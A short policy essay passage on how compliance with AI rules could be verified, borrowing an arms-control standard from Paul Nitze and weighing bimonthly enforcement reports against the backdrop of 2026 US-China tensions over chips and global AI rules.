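Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, a lower standard than certainty. For AI rules, the equivalent would be to detect a halt in enforcement before the regulated companies gained much from it. Yearly totals would come too late. A report on cases every two months, with a few sealed files opened each time, might be fast enough, but nobody has tried this, and it is uncertain how much of a lead a company can build in two months.

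Current politics do not favour even the easy steps. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at Shenzhen. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi's summary that the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", but quotes no Chinese proposal for inspection. Verification is a way of guarding against each other, so Beijing might have to present it as something else.

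Still, a shared report format would fit within the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November, and it would not need a treaty. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where an expiring tariff truce will probably take up much of the time.
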